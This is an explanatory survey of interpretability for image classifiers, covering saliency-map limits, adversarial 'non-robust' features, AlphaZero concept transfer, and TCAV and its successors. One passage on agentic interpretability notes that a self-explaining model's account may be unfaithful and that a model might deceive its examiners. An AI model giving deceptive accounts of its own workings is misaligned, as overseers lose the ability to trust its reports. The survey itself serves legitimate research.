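The manuscript's title page lists no journal or conference. The manuscript misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no method can have both completeness and linearity, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. A computer program has checked that the manuscript's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a given network. The central argument assumes that equally good models rank the features in opposite orders. The numerical results require further assumptions, including that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it.

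The claim also concerns global rankings, whereas a saliency map is local. A map can be faithful to its network even if retraining produces a different map. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so two equally accurate networks may well rely on different ones. A developer who retrains a classifier therefore can't assume that the old maps still apply.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems do not cover several cases. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For questions about a small enough change, the researchers prove that the plain gradient is reliable where SHAP and Integrated Gradients may fail. Completeness can be relied on for questions about how the output at the image differs from the output at the baseline, because the attributions add up to that difference. Knowing how the model was trained might also rule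 out the cases where attribution methods fail.

For other questions they recommend stating the task exactly and then running the model. To learn whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, a researcher can erase it, move it, or add it to X-rays from other hospitals, and record the output each time. Here the question is how the model responds to the altered images themselves, whereas the deletion test uses altered images as a stand-in for something else.

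Testing takes more work as the number of features and combinations grows, and a photograph has far too many pixels to test every combination. The researcher also has to think of the watermark before testing it. A saliency map may highlight it, and running the model on altered X-rays can then show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

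## Whether explanations must be expressed in human concepts

A researcher can test the effect of a watermark on an X-ray because people have a word for it and can erase it. A saliency map contains only a number for each pixel, and whoever looks at it has to work out what the bright pixels have in common. Some researchers therefore want explanations to use concepts, properties such as stripes that recur across images. Laid out in steps, the case for this is:

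1. A reader must be able to use an explanation.
2. People reason about images in concepts and not in pixel values.
3. A pixel map shows where the classifier responded, but not whether the colour, the texture or the shape at that place counted.
4. Explanations should therefore use concepts that people understand.

### Two vector spaces

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, put the problem in mathematical form. The state of a classifier is a list of numbers, either pixel values or activations, so it is a point in a vector space E_m. People work in a different space, E_h, whose axes are human concepts. An interpretation is a function from one to the other:

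$$g: E_m \to E_h$$

If g is linear, the value of each concept is a weighted sum of the model's numbers. A picture of a zebra might have the coordinates (0.9, 0.1) on the axes "striped" and "red". Nobody has a list of all human concepts, so E_h is undefined until someone chooses a few axes. Kim and colleagues define each concept they need with a set of example pictures, and suggest pictures of hairstyles and textures for "curly".

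They concede that g need not be perfect. It may fail to explain some aspects of the model, and it can't cover every concept people have. If g is linear and maps a layer's 512 activations to 20 concepts, the activations can change in at least 492 independent directions without changing the value of any concept. Suppose a network has just two activations, a₁ and a₂, the logit is a₁ + 3a₂, and the only concept is "striped", with the value a₁. When the activations go from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the logit rises from 1 to 7 but the value of "striped" stays at 1. The explanation is easy to read, but it can't express the influence of a₂, which affects the logit more than a₁ does.

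Any summary leaves things out, and a real classifier may make little use of the directions that the concepts miss. Finding out requires examining the classifier, because the concepts that people understand may not be the ones it uses.

### Place and property

Whether a reader can use an explanation depends on who the reader is. The argument for human concepts applies to people who want to understand a decision, such as a doctor with a scan, but not to every use of an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues used a program to turn gradients into boxes around objects, and nobody had to understand the gradients. An engineer who wants to know how a logit responds to a very small change needs the gradient itself, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved reliable for that question. Translating it into a concept such as "stripes" would only lose information.

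Those people do seem to think in concepts, but they can supply the concepts themselves. In the doctors and nurses example, Selvaraju and colleagues recognised faces and hairstyles in the regions Grad-CAM highlighted, which led them to the gender imbalance in the training pictures. The map was useful even though it contained no concepts. However, the researchers were guessing when they interpreted a region as "hairstyle", and the method didn't test that guess.

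A viewer of a saliency map often has to guess which property of the highlighted pixels the classifier used. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values a and b, and one classifier's score is their brightness, a + b, while another's is their contrast, a − b. The plain gradient map, which drops the signs, gives both pixels an importance of 1 in both classifiers. Keeping the signs would distinguish the two classifiers, (1, 1) against (1, −1), but on a zebra's flank the viewer would have to recognise stripes in a pattern of thousands of pluses and minuses. The stripes, the black and white colouring and the bulk of the body all lie on the same pixels, so a bright flank in the map is compatible with a classifier that uses any of them.

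A saliency map is more useful when the competing explanations involve different parts of the image. If a faithful map highlights the hospital's watermark and not the lungs, a radiologist knows enough to distrust the classifier, whether it responded to the shape of the letters or to their brightness. The map doesn't show which property the classifier responded to, but that matters only if the reader's question is about a property.

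Kim and colleagues also complain that saliency maps are poorly suited to questions about a whole class. Each map covers one picture, and the ears may be brighter in the map of one cat picture than in another. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a person would have to go through the pictures one by one, with no way of asking about ears in particular. Someone could add up the importance of ears over thousands of maps, but they would first have to mark the ears in every picture, which brings in the human concept by hand.

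### Unfaithful and unintelligible explanations

In making their case, Kim and colleagues also mention that saliency maps can look alike for trained and randomized networks, change when the pixel values are shifted, and be manipulated by adversarial attacks. These results show that some maps misrepresent how the classifier works. They don't show that people need explanations in concepts, because an explanation that is easy to understand, such as "the classifier used the stripes," can be just as wrong.

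Concept methods run this risk in practice. Kim and colleagues warn that their method can score a "concept" made from even a randomly chosen set of pictures, and they add a statistical test to catch such cases. The method's scores also depend on the gradient of a logit, which Srinivas and Fleuret showed can change completely while the model's probabilities stay the same.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the failed randomization tests might have another cause. If neither people nor the usual measures can distinguish a trained network's maps from an untrained network's, the maps may really be the same, or the measures may be unable to express what the network has learned. The second possibility partly fits Integrated Gradients, since the signs of its maps did change and only a comparison that ignored signs missed this. It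 fits Guided Backpropagation less well, because random weights are enough to explain why its maps resemble the photograph. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues cover every rule for reading an attribution, including rules applied by a computer, so better human understanding would not overcome the limits they prove.

### Patterns that people do not see

The most serious difficulty for the argument comes from classifiers that use patterns people have no concept of. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns by studying adversarial examples, which are images with a change too small to see that makes a classifier give the wrong label. They proposed that these changes alter patterns that do predict the class in ordinary pictures, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the network.

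Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that gives a number for an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change δ:

$$\mathrm{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathrm{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

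Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has a correlation of 0.4 with the label, and an attacker can reduce this to 0.3. The shape is a robust feature because the correlation stays positive. A faint texture might have a correlation of 0.5 that an attacker can reduce to −0.2, which makes it useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only the correlation without an attack, so it will favour the texture.

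To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they took a picture of a dog and changed the pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labeled the picture "cat", although it still looked like the same dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

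| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the network could only get 43.7 per cent right by using the patterns that the small changes had added. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test "cat" and get them wrong.

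The reverse experiment removed those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues began with a network trained to resist attacks. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the training picture did. The new picture contained mainly what the resistant network used. A second network, trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures, was accurate and fairly hard to attack. When the researchers repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to make the pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

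Researchers have objected to parts of this. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the set with random labels, which explains a small part of the accuracy on that set. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which no good classifier could be learned, so some adversarial examples may simply be flaws. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. None of these objections overturns the result in the last row of the table.

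"Invisible" may also be too strong for some adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give, and were right well above chance for most of the images. But choosing a label from a list is much easier than noticing the pattern unprompted, and the pictures Ilyas and colleagues used were nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

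Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case that helps to explain why the gradients of such a classifier look like noise. Two classes have feature values that follow bell curves, with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of

$$x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

so its gradient is Σ⁻¹μ. Take two independent features with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances 1 and 0.01. They are equally informative, because in both the average is one standard deviation away from zero. But the gradient is (1, 10), and the second feature gets ten times the weight although its classes differ by only 0.2. For training against an attacker, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, the classifier behaves as if each variance s were

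$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where λ is smaller for a stronger attacker. With λ = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137 and the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.73). The classifier now depends less on the tiny difference and more on the large one, which fits Etmann and colleagues' finding that robust networks have clearer maps.

The speckle in a gradient map may accurately reflect a classifier's use of faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that make maps look more sensible can hide features the classifier relies on. They conclude that as long as it relies on them, we can't expect an explanation to be both faithful and meaningful to people. An explanation of such a classifier in familiar concepts would be readable only because it leaves out part of what causes the classifier's output.

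Their own experiments weaken that conclusion slightly. The table shows that the classifier uses faint patterns, that these predict the class, and roughly how well. People can understand this description of the model, and it appears to be true, even though nobody has a concept for any single pattern. But they can't have an explanation of which pattern made the network call a particular picture a cat.

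### Concepts that people could learn

People can also learn new concepts. A medical student, for example, learns to see things in an X-ray that she couldn't see a year earlier. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether experts could learn concepts from a machine. They were interested in M − H, the part of machine knowledge (M) that is missing from human knowledge (H). AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, is a good place to look for it because it plays better than any person.

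AlphaZero also has much in common with human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately calculated from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

AlphaZero searches many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a vector in the network's activations that had as few non-zero entries as possible and gave higher values along the preferred line than along the others. They treated each such vector as a candidate concept.

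Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them. First they tried to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. They trained the student on example positions and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The students learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

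The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They compared how well activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games could reconstruct each concept's vector. They kept a concept only if those from AlphaZero's games did better regardless of how many building blocks were allowed, which removed another 27.1 per cent. This is a reasonable measure of what occurs in human games, but the players might be familiar with a concept that doesn't appear in those games.

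Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
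| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the changes they list imply at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts.

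A bigger weakness of the design is that it included a comparison with random positions for the AI students but not for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that players of this level are easily influenced in that way. They call the study a proof of concept.

One concept shows what the grandmasters may have learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew it to the same square. The pawn move had weakened the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards. Yet Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear what the puzzles for the concept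 have in common.

So experts may be able to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers can put into words. That weakens the requirement that explanations use concepts people already have, but it doesn't help with every machine concept. A grandmaster can see all the pieces on the board, but people can't see the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, even when they look at examples, because the examples look like ordinary pictures of dogs.

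### New words and models that teach

Hewitt and colleagues think people should give machine concepts their own names, because even a concept that seems familiar will usually differ from the human one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single activation that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it a "sentiment neuron". Calling it sentiment_M instead would remind people that it only partly matches human sentiment. It would also make it harder for researchers to read what they hope to find into a model.

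They experimented on the language model Gemma. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents this word, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent. The training data was pairs of responses to prompts containing the word, with one response in each pair preferred and the other rejected.

Two of the three words conveyed a human concept to the model. One stood for obeying a requested length. In the tests, the ordinary model never met the requested lengths of several hundred words, but with the new word, many responses did. The other stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model chose 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a given number in 100 attempts, whereas random guessing has a 69 per cent chance in 10. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

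The third word, by contrast, stood for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for an extremely good recipe in this sense and refused when asked for an extremely bad one. Its own average ratings were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference. Hewitt and colleagues used ordinary English to describe what they had learned.

They accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but reply that people couldn't talk efficiently about houses if they had to describe one each time. This argument supports new words only as a convenience for communication, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. They also predict that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines exceed human abilities. Others expect larger models to divide up the world more as people do, and the paper's small experiments don't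 show which prediction is right.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model teach the user. The model would track what the user knows, offer explanations without being asked, and adjust them as the conversation goes on. The paper's examples are hypothetical. A chess program that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positions, and set puzzles to match.

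A model that explains itself fluently is likely to be intelligible, but its account may not be faithful. The proposal gives up completeness and depends on a cooperative model, so Kim and colleagues recommend examining a model's internals directly where safety is at stake or the model might deceive. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering parts of the network while it explains itself and checking its statements against the effects. The method is harder to evaluate than a saliency map because the user's replies are part of it and each conversation is different.

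### Building the concepts in

All these proposals try to explain a model that already exists. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields, designers should instead build models that people can understand from the start. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and Rudin argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could cause great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people don't try to build an alternative.

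Rudin agrees that readers must be able to use an explanation, but wants to achieve this by constraining the model. If people can follow the model's calculation, they don't need a separate function g that may leave things out. Some image classifiers attempt this by first predicting named concepts and then the class. Ilyas and colleagues reach the related conclusion that designers will have to build human priors (assumptions about which features to use) into training to get interpretable models.

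The disagreement is largely about the expense and lost accuracy of limiting models to human concepts. Kim and colleagues point out that replacing a model may be expensive for users who already have one that works well. A classifier limited to human concepts also can't use the faint patterns, which carry real information about the class, as the accuracies in Ilyas and colleagues' table show. Other features may carry the same information, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Designers therefore have to measure the loss of accuracy in a given field.

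### Concepts without a human reader

Other researchers would leave the human reader out of the definition of a good explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. Matching the outputs is not enough. If one program multiplies 6 by 4 and another adds 6 four times, a description of the first is unfaithful to the second even though both give 24.

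This definition doesn't mention people. Whether people can understand the algorithms in a network is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can, call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that the field can't succeed without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the same field, lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

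If a concept can be real even when people can't understand it, then the faint patterns are as much a part of a classifier as its response to stripes. Methods such as sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring directions in the activations without starting from human labels, might find some of these patterns. An engineer could then switch one off and measure the loss in accuracy, or have a program flag every picture in which it is strong, even if nobody could say what those pictures had in common.

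## Testing a model with concept activation vectors

A user can also start with a concept that people already have and test whether a trained classifier responds to it. Kim and colleagues called their method for this Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things, and TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1. The user doesn't have to retrain the network, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its labels. The number describes a whole class of images, so it is a global explanation.

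### From example pictures to a direction

The user defines the concept by choosing pictures that show it. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. The user also collects random pictures for comparison, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer.

Each picture's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary with the concept pictures on one side and the random ones on the other. It computes w·a + b from the activations a, and a positive result means "concept". The weights w are perpendicular to the boundary and point to the concept side. Scaling them to length 1 gives the concept activation vector (CAV):

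$$v = \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random ones. If the two groups form round clouds of the same size, the best boundary lies halfway between the averages, at right angles to the line joining them. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8).

Some later methods, including *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) and *ConEx* (2026), leave out the classifier and always use the difference between the averages. Both cite a thesis by Martin and Weller, who found that using the difference gives more consistent vectors. The two approaches can give very different directions. In Ilyas and colleagues' example with two features, the difference between the averages points along (1, 0.1), but the most accurate linear classifier has weights proportional to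 (1, 10).

Kim and colleagues checked by eye whether their CAVs represented the intended concepts. They sorted pictures by the angle between each picture's activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that this CAV partly represents business suits. They also altered a random image until it matched a CAV as strongly as possible. For "knitted texture" and two breeds of dog, the resulting patterns resembled the concept.

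The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures gives a rough idea of where in the network a concept becomes available. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people were easier at higher layers. But as with AlphaZero's chess concepts, the network may not use a concept that the classifier can detect in a layer.

### From a direction to a score

To find out whether the network uses the concept, TCAV measures what happens to the class's logit when the activations move slightly along the CAV. Write a(x) for the activations of image x at the chosen layer, and h_c for the part of the network above that layer, which turns activations into the logit of class c. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

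$$s(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_c\big(a(x) + \varepsilon v\big) - h_c\big(a(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_c\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

A plain gradient map contains one derivative for each pixel, but here a single derivative covers the whole concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_c : s(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_c|}$$

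where X_c is the set of images with the label c. With the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra pictures, the calculation might be:

| Picture | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The mean of all four is 0.05, because the large negative value nearly cancels the others. If the second gradient were (0, −1.5), the mean would be −0.05 and the score would still be 0.75. A TCAV score therefore measures how often a concept raises the logit, but not by how much.

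Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the size of the derivatives, but they use only the signs because a share between 0 and 1 is easy to interpret. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative. Unless the derivatives are all zero, a score of 0 means that more of the concept would lower the logit for at least some of the images and raise it for none, so the concept isn't irrelevant.

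### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of pictures give a CAV, even if someone chose both at random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues keep the concept pictures, draw a new set of random pictures and train the linear classifier again, typically 500 times. Each run gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar{q} - 0.5}{s_q/\sqrt{n}}$$

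where q̄ is the average score, s_q the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

If both sets of pictures are random, the CAV's score averages 0.5, because swapping the sets is equally likely and reverses the CAV, turning a score of 0.9 into 0.1.

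In practice, the published TCAV code compares the scores with those of random CAVs instead of with a fixed 0.5, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds*. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) does the same with 30 CAVs per concept and finds that the random scores usually average very close to 0.5. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the official code reports the mean score over the different random sets.

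The test removes some misleading results. For example, it rejected the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras at one layer of the GoogLeNet network. But with 500 runs, a very small effect can pass. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then t is 3.35 and p is about 0.0009. All the runs also use the same concept pictures, so they can't show whether other pictures of stripes would give the same result. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100 per cent for the t-test. It proposes comparing each CAV with CAVs trained after shuffling the labels "concept" and "not concept".

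### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts tend to point in similar directions. Suppose a layer's activations average (5, 3) for brown hair, (5, 1) for black hair and (1, 1) for random pictures. Subtracting the random average gives (4, 2) for brown hair and (4, 0) for black hair. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.89 because both mostly represent hair in general.

For such cases, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier to separate one concept from the other, which gives a relative CAV. In the example, the difference between brown and black hair is (0, 2), so the relative CAV is (0, 1) and the part they share cancels out. With more than two concepts, they compare each one with all the others together, for example stripes with a mixture of dots and meshes.

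A relative score only compares concepts with each other. If "striped" scores 0.9 against "dotted" for some class, moving from dots towards stripes raises the class's logit for most images. This could be because stripes count for the class or because dots count against it.

### Zebras, aprons and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV, mostly with relative CAVs, to GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two widely used networks trained on ImageNet. The most important concepts were often the expected ones, such as stripes for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had generated a typical dumbbell image from a network, and the dumbbell had an arm attached.

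Other results pointed to biases in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had received labels for gender or race. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, read the same charts as showing high scores for both East Asian and African people. They also note that green scored high for fire engines, and infer that many of the photographs came from countries with red and green fire engines. The green could also have come from trees behind the vehicles, because a TCAV score doesn't show where in a picture the network found the concept.

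These findings mostly match what a person would expect, which is weak evidence that they reflect how the network works. Someone who counted what appears in photographs of zebras and aprons would have produced much the same list without examining a network. A medical example is more informative because the scores differed from what people expected.

The classifier in that example uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as tiny aneurysms or the scars of laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade.

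The classifier also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, as you would expect if it gave too much weight to those aneurysms. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give them less weight. TCAV can't do that, but it gave her something specific to correct. The evidence comes from one classifier and one doctor, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether changing how the classifier uses the aneurysms would remove the error.

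### A photograph with a caption

Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with saliency maps in an experiment where they knew roughly what the explanation should be. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object. In the others, each caption had a fixed chance, up to 100 per cent, of being replaced with a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a version with a different chance of replacement. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

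To find out whether each network used the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. They concluded that the network used the object if accuracy stayed high, and that it had depended on the caption if accuracy fell. This test is only approximate, because a network that had learned both could rely mainly on the caption when there was one and still do well without it.

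The TCAV scores used object CAVs made from pictures of each class, and caption CAVs made from captioned pictures in which all the other pixels were shuffled, leaving only the words legible. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score were high for all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise in the captions, because a network learns less from unreliable captions, and the object's TCAV score rose too.

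They then showed 50 online workers Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps from the networks with 0 and 100 per cent noise. Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the object and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

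Workers using the maps correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either rated the two about equally or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with 0 per cent noise, and saw no difference for the network trained with 100 per cent noise, although its captions had been random words. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

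The result is especially bad for saliency maps because the question should suit them. The object and the caption are in different places, so the workers didn't have to guess which property of a region the network had used. The maps may have failed because letters have sharp edges, which can appear in an Integrated Gradients map whether or not the network uses them, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. They found that whenever one method's maps led to the right answer, the other's did not. The average of 52 per cent therefore combines maps that helped with maps that misled, and a user who didn't know the answer couldn't have told them apart.

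The experiment covered only three classes and two saliency methods, and it left out Grad-CAM. It also didn't test whether people can use TCAV scores, because the workers saw only saliency maps and the researchers compared the scores with the ground truth themselves. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) states that people almost always identified the right network from TCAV scores, but the original paper reports no such test. A person who sees 0.9 for the object and 0.4 for the caption could presumably identify the network easily, but only because the researchers had already chosen the right two concepts to compare.

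That choice matters in practice. In a later study with 200 participants, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed people TCAV scores (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The participants rejected a flawed classifier only if the researchers had warned them about possible flaws beforehand.

De Santis and colleagues repeated the caption experiment using tags, which were coloured squares containing a letter, placed at random in the picture. They trained five networks with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pictures, then tested them on pictures with the wrong tag. The more tagged pictures a network had trained on, the more the wrong tags lowered its accuracy. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags. For the other four, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, and the scores didn't reflect how the balance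 between the two changed.

This conflicts with the close match that Kim and colleagues found. The studies used different networks and pictures, and De Santis and colleagues were promoting a rival method. But their explanation follows from the formula. If the object and the tag both raise the logit in nearly every picture, both score close to 1, even if one raises it ten times as much.

### Measuring how much a concept contributes

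Schrouff and colleagues point out that TCAV also has the saturation problem of plain gradients. If a concept has already had its full effect on the model's output for an image, the derivative along its CAV is 0, and TCAV doesn't count the image as positive.

Their method, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), applies the idea of Integrated Gradients along the CAV. For an image with activations a and a baseline with activations a′,

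$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((a - a')\cdot v\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_c\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\cdot v\; d\alpha$$

where h_c now gives the probability of the class. One baseline they propose removes some of the concept from the image's own activations, so that a′ = a − λv. The distance along the CAV is then λ, and the integral is the average slope over that distance, so the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ICS} = h_c(a) - h_c(a - \lambda v)$$

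ICS is the drop in the output when the concept is reduced by λ. If the concept has already had its full effect, the drop can be large even though the derivative is 0. The user has to choose λ, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small value makes every concept look unimportant, while a large one can make every direction look relevant. ICS explains one image at a time, and averaging it over many images gives a global score.

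One experiment compared TCAV and ICS on pictures of red or green bars, each either vertical or horizontal. A network learned to recognise the orientation and got every test picture right. Colour was unrelated to orientation, so it could not help the network tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. TCAV nevertheless found colour significant in two of the network's three layers. ICS gave colour a score near 0, and orientation about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

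For irrelevant concepts, TCAV scores tended to be close to 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. This can happen, for example, when the network is linear above the chosen layer. The gradient of the logit is then the same for every image, so the derivative along any CAV has the same sign for the whole class, and the score can only be 0 or 1. This is always true at the last hidden layer, because the logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

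On ImageNet's "basketball" class, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, race 0.91 and gender 0.85. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were no different from chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is free of bias. Their network also differed from those in which Kim and colleagues found links with race and gender. But those earlier findings use only the sign of each concept's effect, so they don't show how much either concept changed a prediction.

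De Santis and colleagues add location as well as size. They average the CAV over positions to get one weight p_i for each feature map A^i, and combine the maps much as Grad-CAM does:

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i A^i\Big)$$

The result shows where the network detects the concept, regardless of the class. To measure how much the concept contributed to the class, the method applies Integrated Gradients to the activations and counts mainly the contributions from feature maps and locations that match the concept. For an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit.

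In the experiment with tags, these contributions followed the networks' accuracy more closely than TCAV scores did. They also helped reveal that the network trained with tags on every picture had unexpectedly learned to call any picture without a "C" or a "T" a zebra. It ignored the "Z" tag on the zebras, and both the new method and the saliency maps indicated that this tag was unimportant. A concept defined by the presence of something would not have revealed the rule, because the network was responding to the absence of the "C" and "T" tags.

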